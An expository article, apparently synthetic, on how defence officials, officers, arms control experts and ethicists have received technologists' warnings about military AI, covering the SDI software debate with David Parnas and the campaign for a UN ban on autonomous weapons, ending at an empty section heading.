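# How military and security professionals have received warnings about AI from technologists

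## Who warned, who answered, and what was in dispute

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have warned armed forces and governments against trusting software with decisions in war. AI researchers gave similar warnings in the 2010s, followed by the heads of AI companies. These technologists speak from knowledge of how the machines work, and rarely from experience of fighting. Defence officials, serving and retired officers, arms control experts and philosophers of war have answered them. Some agreed, while others called the warnings naive, and much of the dispute is about what these critics meant by "naive".

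Some warnings concern autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Technologists have feared that these weapons will mistake civilians for soldiers, that opposing systems will react to each other faster than commanders can follow, and that cheap versions will reach militias and terrorists. They have mostly asked for a ban, or for a rule that keeps a person in charge of each attack.

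The other family of warnings concerns loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Those who give this warning usually have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and the most pessimistic predict human extinction. The remedies proposed range from safety tests to a halt in building more capable systems.

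Military officers can judge warnings about autonomous weapons from experience, because they know the jobs these weapons do and can compare a machine with a tired gunner. Nobody has fought a superintelligence, so officers can judge a warning about loss of control only by its argument, which is about computer science.

### Three audiences

The defence establishment consists of defence ministries, the armed forces, their advisers and the officials who set military policy. Its members train to deter or defeat an opponent who adapts, and they answer for the lives of the people they send to fight. They are easy to blame if they give up a weapon and an enemy then uses it on their troops, but it is much harder to blame anyone for an arms race.

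Military and security organizations also have their own warning specialists, with their own vocabulary. Proctor (2024), in a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, distinguishes warning as a mission, a communication and a mindset, and divides the mission into four functions. The four include exploratory warning, which surveys a changing landscape of threats to guide strategy and spending; transition warning, which follows a specific threat so that officials can carry out a plan or take preventive action; and dynamic warning, which supports tactical choices such as how to posture forces. Technologists' warnings are nearly always exploratory. These warnings seldom specify an enemy, a place or a date, and they compete for attention with every other long-range concern.

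Arms control experts are diplomats, scholars and analysts who work on treaties and other limits on weapons. They want to know whether inspectors could detect cheating, whether the states that matter would sign, and whether a weapon gives its owner a reason to shoot first. This makes them likely allies of technologists who want limits, but tough critics of any limit that nobody can verify. Software is hard for them to deal with because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical from the outside.

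The security field itself owes much to experts who persuaded governments. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the international practice of nuclear arms control largely to a group of American specialists. No nuclear war had happened, so leaders based their expectations of one on theories and abstract models that the specialists supplied. Technologists who warn of losing control of AI are similarly asking to be heard on the basis of theories and models of something that has not happened.

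Military ethicists study the morality of war and teach it, often to future officers at military academies. They ask who bears responsibility for a wrongful death, and what a commander owes to civilians and to his own soldiers. The duty to soldiers can give an ethicist reason to support a new weapon if it can take a soldier's place in the line of fire.

Both sides of the argument include insiders, meaning people who have held a post in the armed forces, a defence ministry or an intelligence service.

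### The trouble with "autonomous"

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that navies mount on ships to shoot down incoming missiles. Guns of this type have been in service since the 1970s. Once the crew has set the criteria and switched the gun on, it can find, track and fire at whatever meets them, because a missile may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that "no one can agree" on what the term "autonomous weapon" means. The Phalanx gun is one under Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which covers any system that can select and engage targets after activation, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. The French government has reserved the term for weapons that can change their own rules of operation, which the Phalanx cannot do.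 The British defence ministry has distinguished automated systems, which carry out complicated tasks, from autonomous ones, which can decide on a course of action without human oversight, and the Phalanx seems to be only automated. Some definitions are loose enough to include land mines.

Diplomats have tried to settle it under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states have discussed these weapons since 2014 and decide by consensus. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on a description. It covers weapons and technological components that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, "in a way that results in loss of life". Just before the group adopted it, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair put on record that systems are judged by their capability, whatever their designers intended.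 He added that a system is not excluded when people choose only a class of targets and the machine picks among them. On that reading, the description probably covers the Phalanx, because it can fire on crewed aircraft even though its designers meant it for missiles.

It is still unclear what counts as part of an autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of December 2025, had required a "functionally integrated" combination of weapon and components, but the final version dropped those words. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this matters for networks in which one sensor spots a target, a second system confirms it and a third fires, and the parts may swap roles from one attack to the next. A distant radar might then count as part of a weapon because it could send data to one, and governments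 might have to give it the legal review required for new weapons. Sari is unsure whether the diplomats intended this.

Defining autonomous weapons does not by itself ban them. In a 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed that states prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. These rules would still allow a ship's gun to fire at missiles. Still, a government that fears for its ship defences has good reason to fight over the definition before it discusses any prohibition. The UN campaign for a treaty has moved slowly, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the latest failure, in November 2026, to American and Russian opposition.

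Two more terms recur in these arguments. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. Meaningful human control is the demand that a person understand and decide each use of force closely enough to be accountable for it. Writing for a women's peace organisation in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, Varella (2026) treats human control as something strong international rules must uphold.

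The central issue is when people exercise judgement. A Phalanx crew does so before the attack, when it sets the criteria and decides that the surrounding sea and sky are clear enough to switch the gun on. Whether that counts as deciding "each use of force" depends on how much can change before the gun fires. Perhaps very little can change in a few minutes at sea, but a great deal can change over several hours in a town. Turkey's delegate told the expert group that its references to control set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Campaigners who want a person to decide on each attack are asking for more than that.

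### Four grounds for rejection

A listener can turn a warning down for at least four reasons, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

The warning may be technically wrong. An engineer might reply that a particular sensor already distinguishes a tank from a school bus more reliably than a pilot can. Trials can settle whether that is true, at least for that sensor in the type of terrain tested.

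One argument against restraint is that rivals may not comply. Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, said in 2016 that the Pentagon would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, but might need to reconsider because authoritarian regimes might do so. Someone who argues this way can fully accept the danger and still deny that one side's restraint would reduce it. The record of past treaties and the prospects for inspection are both relevant to this argument.

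Requiring human approval may also lead to deaths. If a sailor had to approve every shot from a Phalanx, some missiles would get through and kill the crew. People may die with or without the requirement, and the disagreement is about how many would die in each case, which nobody can be sure of before a war.

A retired general might also object that someone who has never commanded troops under fire cannot know what a commander needs. This doesn't refute the technical claim, because a programmer ignorant of tactics can still be right that a program will fail. The objection is stronger against the programmer's remedy, since choosing one takes some knowledge of how forces fight.

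Military and security professionals who call a technologist naive usually mean that the technologist trusts adversaries too much or knows too little about war. Neither objection shows that the software will work. The word is also vague enough to waste effort on both sides, since a technologist may take it as a technical criticism and respond with better technical evidence, which doesn't address either objection.

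### How officials weigh a warning

Political scientists call a group of experts who shape policy together an "epistemic community". Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, described it as a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Ordinary professions lack the shared values, while campaign groups share values but have no agreed account of causes. Haas wrote that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on, and he used this difference as a test for telling the two apart.

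Officials turn to such people when they are uncertain, and it often takes a crisis to break their habits. They may want to understand cause and effect or their own state's interests. They may also want help defending a policy they have already chosen and someone to share the blame if it fails, and they can use expert data to justify waiting. When the experts split into factions, Haas found, officials tend to decide on political grounds. A community can agree and persuade a government but still be mistaken, and Haas acknowledged that he was studying the influence of advice, not its correctness.

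Technologists meet this standard only in part. Opponents of autonomous weapons share values and a policy aim, but part of their case consists of predictions about strategy and the spread of arms, where a computer science degree gives them no special authority. Those who warn of loss of control stay closer to their own subject, but colleagues with the same training dispute how likely it is. Haas's account suggests that politics will decide both cases unless a shock intervenes. It also suggests that bureaucracies will resist from within, since he saw them as working largely to preserve their missions and budgets.

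In *Warning about War* (2019), Christoph Meyer of King's College London, with Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, examined how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations received warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Meyer had grown suspicious of the usual story, in which clear warnings reach leaders who lack the will to act, and he says in King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) that the study challenges such accounts. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) had already urged scholars to distinguish mere signs of trouble from actual warnings. The conclusion of *Warning about War*, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019), reports that most of the analysis that reached officials either was not presented as a warning or buried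 the warning in hedges and routine reporting.

They single out six factors that shape whether a warning persuades:

- how hard the particular case is to diagnose
- how much political capital a government has at stake in the country concerned
- the capacities and credibility of the warners inside government
- whether a few highly credible outsiders engage
- how many other problems compete for attention
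- what policy officials already favour

Nothing in the list requires bad faith from anyone. A true warning can fail because it arrived in a busy week from a stranger.

In *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (2019), the same researchers, Meyer, De Franco and Otto, find that warnings mix claims about knowledge (what will happen), relevance (why it matters to the listener) and action (what to do). This distinction helps clarify the four grounds of rejection. Technologists have the most authority on claims about knowledge. An official who says the technology works differently is disputing those claims, while one who says that rivals will cheat, or that the remedy will kill sailors, is disputing the claim about action and may accept everything the technologist said about the technology.

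Officials' trust in the warner matters as much as the content of the warning. Meyer (2020) writes in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* that officials hear warnings constantly, typically with a request for money attached, and are trained to look for the interest behind the claim. The warners who succeed tend to have earlier personal contact with the decision-maker, a good track record, a feel for the official's agenda, a similar political outlook and a willingness to risk their careers. A professor who writes to a defence minister for the first time has perhaps two of these five. Meyer recommends open letters as a way for outsiders to pool their credibility. But he also finds that foreign-policy officials often trust secret reports from human sources more than expert judgement from open sources, and technologists can offer mostly the latter.

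Officials also reason from the last case they remember. European governments had planned for influenza when the coronavirus came, and many people in Britain remembered criticism of the government for overreacting to swine flu in 2009. Likewise, a general who thinks of AI as a kind of guided missile will prepare for a better version of that weapon.

These findings do not fully apply to AI. All four of the book's conflicts did break out, so the cases are little help in judging how often officials are right to ignore a warning. Technologists, unlike the diplomats who warned about Darfur, also often ask officials to give up something they are building, which probably makes officials look harder for a hidden interest.

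Meyer's advice on remedies contains a dilemma. Officials respond best to a warning that includes something they can do today, but a warner loses credibility by proposing something they consider politically impossible. A ban on a weapon that rivals are developing can easily sound impossible. But officials also misjudge what is possible. Early in 2020 the British government regarded lockdowns like those in China and Italy as inconceivable and did not study them in depth, yet it imposed one that March.

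## Computer scientists against missile-defence software, 1983 to 1987

In 1983 the United States government began two research programmes that would give computers a much larger part in war. In March, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", and asked scientists for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The other programme came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon. *Strategic Computing* (1983), a DARPA plan dated that October, proposed a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for military use. The agency chose three applications to start with: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system to help an aircraft carrier group manage battles.

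### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Opponents within the field gathered around Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace the group to a 1981 mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where computer scientists could work without depending on military grants. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had worked on the American air-defence network SAGE early in his career. The group copied its structure from Physicians for Social Responsibility, an association of doctors opposed to nuclear war.

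Members disagreed about whether to call military computing wrong or only unworkable. Lucy Suchman, who decades later wrote in support of limits on autonomous weapons, led discussions on the question. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted the group to stick to what computers cannot do. The group mostly followed him in public, and its best-known early statement was that computer failure or human error could start a nuclear war.

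In 1984 Ornstein, Smith and Suchman criticised Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They wrote that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They considered this limit fundamental, so they asked that AI be kept out of decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

They persuaded few of their colleagues. The programme had broad support among computer scientists, including others at the Xerox centre, and *Strategic computing at DARPA*, a 1985 assessment in the field's leading magazine, called it ambitious and perhaps overscheduled "but basically sound". DARPA spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. The programme did eventually lose direction. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, reports that managers tried at least eight times to impose a scheme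 on it, and that what remained was absorbed into a federal supercomputing effort after about 1990. There is no sign that CPSR's critique contributed much to this.

### Parnas's argument

SDI needed "battle management" software to connect its sensors to its weapons. The software would have to detect a launch, track the missiles, distinguish warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether the shot had worked. Edward Wegman, who headed mathematical research at the Office of Naval Research, told *Science* in April 1985 that nobody wanted "a few lines of bad code" to set off a nuclear weapon, as quoted in the essay *Star Wars*. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky recalls explaining the software problem to readers of *The Atlantic* that June.

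David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, sat on the panel that advised the SDI office on computing for battle management. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and enclosed eight short essays with his letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) stressed that he had never objected to defence work as such and had spent more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft. He had also worked full time at the Office of Naval Research from 1980 to 1982. He was still a Navy consultant when he told The New York Times (1985) that scientists had a duty to admit "we have no technological magic".

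His argument starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A bridge that carries a slightly heavier lorry bends slightly more, so engineers can calculate how it will behave between the loads they have tested. Software offers no such assurance. A tiny change in the input can produce a completely different result, and a large program has far too many possible states for anyone to test them all. Programmers therefore reach reliability by trial and error: they release a program, see how it fails and repair it. Parnas held that a missile shield could not go through this process, for several reasons:

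- Programmers would not know the threat. Fire-control software contains assumptions about how targets move and how to separate a signal from noise, and the Soviet Union could change its warheads and decoys, even on the day of the attack.
- They could not predict which of their own satellites and communication links would survive. Engineers knew how to write software that keeps working after partial failures, but only where failures were rare, independent and familiar, with spare capacity and forgiving deadlines. An attack would offer none of these.
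- Nobody could run a realistic test. Even minor changes to aircraft software called for ground tests and then flights in conditions close to combat, and errors still turned up in battle.
- Nobody could fix the software in use. The Navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war would be over too soon for that.

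The program would also be the largest anyone had attempted, and it would have to connect sensors and weapons whose designs kept changing. Parnas concluded that no one could ever "believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

Parnas argued that nobody could know beforehand that the shield would work, however much money was spent. A president would need that knowledge to rely on the shield instead of the threat of retaliation. This claim is narrower than saying that the shield would fail, since an untested program might work the first time by luck. Parnas added that he could not build the system himself even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect twenty years of research to change this.

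He also rejected the solutions that supporters of missile defence had in mind. In 1977 the Navy had asked him to rebuild one of its real-time programs with the best academic methods. The job should have taken two to four years but was still going on, and the methods reduced errors without eliminating them. AI at the time largely meant programs built from experts' rules of thumb. He trusted these even less than ordinary code, because programmers simply added a rule whenever a case went wrong. He also doubted that any human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Nor did he think mathematical proof would solve the problem. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, which nobody could write for an unknown attack. Proof techniques have since improved enormously, but they still cannot predict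 what an enemy will do.

In his last essay on missile defence, David Parnas wrote that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued, and that none had built battle-management software. People had told him that they knew the software was impossible but wanted the project to go on because it might pay for good research.

### The panel's reply

The panel finished its work without Parnas and delivered its report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), that December. Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California chaired the panel. Most of the other members were computer scientists and engineers from universities, industry and the Office of Naval Research, and one was a retired Air Force major general. The official answer to Parnas therefore came mainly from people in his own profession, who thanked him in the report and argued with him about computing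 rather than about his grasp of war.

They conceded a great deal:

| Parnas's point | The panel's position |
|---|---|
| Large programs always contain errors | Accepted, but designers can make a system that tolerates them |
| The threat will change unpredictably | Accepted, so engineers must be able to replace parts quickly |
| No full-scale test is possible short of war | Accepted, but tests of the parts can stand in for it |
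| Nobody can repair the software mid-battle | Answered with software that checks itself and with spare equipment |
| AI, proofs and new methods will not solve the problem | Accepted: none is sufficient by itself |
| Nobody could trust the finished system | Rejected |

The panel put much of the blame on the contractors, who had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an extra that would account for less than 5 per cent of the cost. An earlier Pentagon study, the Fletcher Report, had warned against this. The panel judged the resulting designs infeasible because they required overly complicated software that nobody could test adequately.

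The panel wanted a decentralised system instead. Satellites would form small battle groups, each able to fight on its own under a chain of command like an army's. Preliminary simulations suggested that if each weapon platform chose its own targets while enemy missiles were still climbing, the defence would need only about 20 per cent more shots than with perfect coordination. In return, the software would be much simpler, and engineers could test one group and infer how all of them would perform. The panel pointed out that planners already reasoned this way about American nuclear missiles, which nobody had ever launched all at once. If a type of missile hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners could expect a similar rate in war, since one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

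That inference depends on the assumption that failures are independent. Two unlinked satellites can still be designed around the same mistaken assumption about the enemy, and a decoy that fools one sensor will probably fool every other sensor of the same type. The panel saw part of this problem. It recommended equipment from different vendors, with different software, but asked for research into whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes. It also wanted to keep some coordination in the middle of the missiles' flight, which it admitted engineers would have to test by simulation.

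The panel had no workable design to show. It expressed its "firm conviction" that one existed, but acknowledged that no analytical method could establish whether the software for a given design was feasible. It proposed building prototypes to find out.

The panel also had a more modest goal than the one Reagan had announced. It expected the first deployments only to stop enough warheads to make a Soviet attack less certain of success. A defence that let some warheads through might do that, but it would not make nuclear missiles obsolete, as Reagan wanted. The panel therefore left Parnas's objection to Reagan's goal largely unanswered.

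In February 1986 the SDI office circulated the report with a memo in which it agreed with the report's diagnosis. The office described battle management and communications as potentially the "long pole in the tent", the part most likely to hold up everything else.

The two sides had also met in a public debate that CPSR sponsored at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1985. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, another computer scientist, faced Cohen and Charles Seitz, who had both stayed on the panel. When Cohen cited the space shuttle as complex software that worked, Parnas replied that NASA can delay a launch, whereas a president cannot call Moscow to postpone a nuclear war. Bowyer (2002), in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, a guide to teaching the debate, deliberately simplifies the exchange to Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". He finds Parnas's technical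 argument essentially correct and unrefuted.

Other computer scientists thought Parnas had overreached. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected in notes headed *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents even the most complex programs from being verified. That is a fair reply to the claim that the task is impossible in principle, but it doesn't solve the problem of the missing specification.

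Politicians had an argument for missile defence that held even if Parnas was right about the software. Bowyer notes that some of Reagan's admirers credit SDI with helping to break the Soviet Union, which strained itself to respond, whether or not the shield could ever have worked. Donald Rumsfeld, as defense secretary in 2001, similarly argued that even a faulty missile defence would make an enemy hesitate.

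### Why this warning got a hearing

Computer experts had made similar objections before. Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of science and weapons, compared the debate over SDI with the one over anti-missile defences in the late 1960s. Kanakia, reporting on a talk by Slayton in *Who Speaks for Science?*, writes that opponents in the earlier debate easily dismissed the computer experts as pessimists. Slayton's book *Arguments that Count* explains that the government's scientific advisers had no way to analyse the risks of computers, so they assessed what they could analyse with physics, such as radars and missiles. By the 1980s computing had become a recognised science, and its practitioners had seats on Pentagon panels. Parnas's resignation from one of these panels put the issue on the front page of *The New York Times*.

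In *Speaking as scientists*, Slayton found that physicists reached some consensus on SDI by appealing to laws of nature, while computer professionals stayed divided between theory and practice. The computer professionals had no comparable law to settle how reliable a future program could be. Haas's work on expert communities suggests that officials decide on political grounds when experts are split. The programme continued, at a cost of about $22 billion over eight years.

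Parnas's professional record was probably the biggest reason he was heard. CPSR had been making technical arguments for two years, and Jacky's article had appeared only weeks earlier, but neither had the same effect. Parnas wrote software for Navy aircraft, so it was hard to portray him as unfamiliar with military needs. He kept that experience relevant by confining himself to software, since it would have given him no special authority on Soviet intentions. This focus cannot fully explain his influence, because CPSR's critique of Strategic Computing was also largely technical.

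Parnas also drew attention because Reagan had made a very public and expensive promise, and reporters had an obvious use for an expert who said it could not be kept. Strategic Computing involved no such promise. The two cases differ in so many ways that it is impossible to say how much attention Parnas's credentials would have brought him without the controversy.

Officials already knew that software was a problem before he resigned. Cimbala (2014), in *Review Essay (No. 21)*, quotes Slayton's finding that software was the dominant computing challenge "from the very first Defense Department studies of Star Wars". His resignation made it much harder for officials to treat software as a detail for contractors.

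### The record since

The United States never built the shield that Reagan described, so Parnas's central claim was never directly tested. By 2005, when his twenty years ended, the country had begun to deploy a much smaller system against long-range missiles, with interceptors in Alaska and California. That system had hit its target in 8 of 16 tests by 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*.

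Battlefield defences offer better evidence because they have been used in combat. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot had intercepted all six of its targets on the test range. In the war, Iraqi Scud missiles broke up and corkscrewed unpredictably as they fell, and independent analysts working from video counted that Patriots missed at least 28 of 29. The designers had also assumed that crews would run the system for a few hours at a time. In Saudi Arabia crews ran it for days, a small timing error accumulated, and on 25 February, the day before corrected software arrived, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 Americans.

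Parnas had described both kinds of failure, an enemy weapon that behaved unexpectedly and an error that tests had missed. The Patriot also illustrates his view that software can improve through use. In the 2003 Iraq war, according to the US Army, a newer Patriot stopped all nine missiles that threatened the sites it was defending, although Patriots also shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. The Patriot's engineers had had twelve years to learn from the 1991 war, but a shield against a full Soviet attack would have had to work without such experience.

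## The campaign for a UN ban on autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons started outside government and opposed a whole class of weapons, most of which nobody had yet built. David Parnas, by contrast, had criticised a single system as a member of a Pentagon panel.

In September 2009 the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow met in Sheffield and founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Human pilots on the ground flew American drones at the time, but the founders expected armed forces to hand more of the pilots' work to software, and wanted governments to discuss limits first. The committee had expertise but no means of lobbying dozens of foreign ministries. Human Rights Watch and its allies had the means to do so, and some of their staff had worked on the campaign against landmines.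 In April 2013 these groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London, with the committee as a member. They asked for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before any army fielded them.

That February, Human Rights Watch had emailed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to ask for his support. Russell describes the exchange in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022). Human Rights Watch warned that a robot might shoot children playing with toy guns, and that robots lack the compassion that can restrain a soldier. Russell, who had spent more than a decade working on verification of the nuclear test ban, replied by suggesting a professional code telling computer scientists not to design algorithms that can decide to kill people. He thought any normal person would agree. He later concluded that being right matters little in arms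 control, and that a case resting on merit alone can backfire.

### Russell in Geneva

In 2015 Russell addressed the CCW meeting as an AI expert. He had to explain autonomy, judge whether anyone could build autonomous weapons, and weigh the case for having them.

He compared an autonomous weapon to a chess program. The programmer writes and starts it, but it soon reaches positions nobody has seen before and picks its own moves. A weapon likewise chooses targets based on what its camera records after launch. This matters even if the machine is neither conscious nor malicious, because the person who launches it approves an attack without the information that will determine who dies.

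Russell was puzzled by the estimate of his allies, Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners, who said that the weapons could arrive "within 20 to 30 years". His colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops", and the British defence ministry thought some degree of autonomy was "probably achievable now" in some scenarios. Russell sided with the roboticists because the parts already existed. Quadcopters could fly in formation through narrow windows, and self-driving cars had software that tracked pedestrians. He thought a weapon would be easier to build than a self-driving car because the car must not make any mistakes, while an army could accept a weapon that worked 80 per cent of the time and send three if it worried about failure.

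If the three weapons fail independently, at least one succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time. But three weapons running the same program can all misread the same scene. The Eastport panel's satellites had the same weakness. The calculation also leaves out anyone a failed weapon hits by mistake.

The early reports of use come from Libya and Ukraine. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones hunting retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, but it did not establish that a drone acting alone had killed anyone. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously* (2026) describes a firmer case from two years ago, when a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine. It says this was probably the first time that autonomous drones killed people. The drones' maker says that AI identified the targets. Nine years is much longer than the roboticists' estimate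 of 18 months, but they were estimating when someone could build such a weapon, which tends to happen well before an army uses one. The campaigners' estimate was clearly too long.

Their caution may also have helped their opponents. When Russell spoke at the CCW again in November 2017, at the premiere of the film *Slaughterbots*, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why delegates were discussing "science fiction". He said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years, although the Turkish manufacturer had unveiled the Kargu earlier that year. His estimate was close to the campaign's own.

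American and British delegates argued more persuasively that automated targeting could be more precise and so spare civilians. Russell accepted that software might one day recognise targets better than people do, but he objected that the argument assumes armies will use autonomous weapons only where they now use piloted drones. If more groups use them, more often and in more confusing places, civilian deaths could rise even if the error rate per strike falls. He came to think that both sides had paid too much attention to accuracy.

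Russell preferred to appeal to national self-interest. A weapon that needs no operator can be small and cheap, and one person can launch any number of them. He told the diplomats that this would eventually produce a new kind of weapon of mass destruction, available to states and groups that could never afford an air force.

The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked Russell's talk very much, but the American and British ambassadors did not. Russell suspected that the US and Britain wanted to stay ahead of any enemy who developed AI weapons. The three countries that supported him had little to lose, since a ban would restrain richer militaries more than their own, and their support probably did not help him persuade the US government.

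Russell hoped the Americans would remember biological weapons. American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson in 1966 that such weapons would become cheap and widespread, and in 1969 Richard Nixon renounced them because he had become convinced that they would reduce American security. The parallel is only partial, because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attack and little use for germs on a battlefield, whereas autonomous weapons seem likely to be useful in ordinary fighting. A president who renounced them would therefore be taking a much bigger risk than Nixon, who gave up little military capability.

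### The open letter and its first critics

Russell and other researchers decided that presentations alone would not win the argument. In July 2015 they published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. It was signed by 4,667 AI researchers, including almost all the leaders of the field, and nearly 27,000 other people. The letter stated that autonomous weapons were feasible within years, not decades. It predicted that if any major power pushed ahead with developing them, an arms race would follow, and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists through the black market.

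The word "offensive" presumably exempted defensive guns like the Phalanx. But such guns can also protect an invasion fleet, and the letter did not explain how a treaty would separate defensive from offensive uses. The signatories were also better qualified to judge what engineers could build than whether states would comply with a treaty.

Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, attacked the letter on the second point within days. He called the ban unrealistic and dangerous, and compared it to asking states to give up nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War. He argued that governments would keep working in secret for fear that others were doing the same, and that terrorists would ignore the treaty, so it would disarm only the states that complied. These objections do not contradict the researchers' technical claims.

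Russell's essay partly answers this. He calls the bans on chemical and biological weapons "quite effective", and thinks this is partly because they are morally simple. A stigma can discourage companies and most governments even if a few cheat. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Wallace was right that a treaty would not stop a determined state, but he gave less weight to the difference between a secret programme and an open market. That difference matters a great deal if the main fear is militias getting cheap weapons.

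Chris Jenks, a law professor who had served in the US Army as an infantry officer and then as a lawyer, argued in *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-de-Sacs* (2016) that the campaign had stirred up panic about future robots when armies had for decades used weapons that select and attack targets. He therefore saw little sense in a pre-emptive ban and suggested narrowing the demand to a moratorium on newer systems meant mainly to attack people.

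The campaigners had already conceded some of this. Russell's argument excludes anti-missile systems, which he considers autonomous but not lethal because they aim at missiles. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the campaign's global coordinator, wanted diplomats to discuss existing weapons to work out which kinds of autonomy are acceptable. Jenks's narrower target also resembles the ICRC's later proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people directly. His criticism was most useful as advice on drafting, and treaty advocates have largely moved in that direction.

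### Robert Work calls the campaign immoral

By 2019 the campaign had 113 member organisations in 57 countries. China supported a ban on using the weapons but reserved the right to build them, and no other major military power supported a ban of any kind. Robert Work had by then left his post as deputy defense secretary, where he had led the Pentagon's push into AI. Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots 'Unethical' & 'Immoral'* (2019) reports that he lost patience with the campaigners while speaking at a conference at Johns Hopkins University.

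Work said that the campaign was trying to ban an unsupervised machine that picks its own targets, and that "the weapon doesn't exist!" He said it might never be feasible, and he saw no evidence that a Western army would use one. In his view, the campaigners were willing to sacrifice American troops and accept more civilian deaths to guard against the small chance that someone would build it, which he called "terribly unethical" and immoral. He was more worried about AI in nuclear command.

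Banning weapons that don't exist would not by itself kill anyone, so Work's accusation of immorality rested on a further claim about the ban's scope. He claimed that the proposed wording was broad enough to outlaw AI that helps analysts, artillery crews and pilots find targets more precisely. If so, the ban would keep out tools that prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths. No treaty text existed yet, so the accusation depends on how diplomats would draft it.

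Wareham first treated the attack as a sign of progress, which doesn't answer it. She then said the campaign wanted a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force, which would in effect prohibit only fully autonomous weapons. She agreed that those weapons did not exist yet and said the campaign aimed to stop them in advance. She also argued that national policies like the Pentagon's were no substitute for international law.

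According to Wareham, a pilot could keep a targeting aid as long as the pilot made the decision. Whether a pilot has met that condition can be hard to judge. A pilot with four seconds to accept a computer's suggestion formally makes the decision, but may have no chance to check the suggestion. A strict treaty could forbid that arrangement, in which case Work would have been right that the treaty covered weapons he wanted to keep.

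Russell was not a member of the campaign, and he agreed with Work on much. He thought reasonable people could differ over undersea weapons and air superiority fighters, and that his objection about mass destruction did not apply to those weapons. But he found it unreasonable to call people immoral for estimating the probability of misuse differently. He suggested that Work propose his own treaty language to allow the beneficial uses and prevent weapons of mass destruction. Work had offered no way to stop anyone from using small autonomous weapons in large numbers, and Russell doubted that major powers would accept low limits on weapons that stayed legal.

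Work's factual claims have not held up well. The Bakhmut attack came about five years after he made them. His confidence in Western restraint is also hard to reconcile with his own 2016 remark that authoritarian rivals might force a change in Pentagon policy. Ukraine had a practical reason to give its drones more autonomy, because Russian jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Work's claim about lives remains untested because no ban has taken effect.

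### A limit by size

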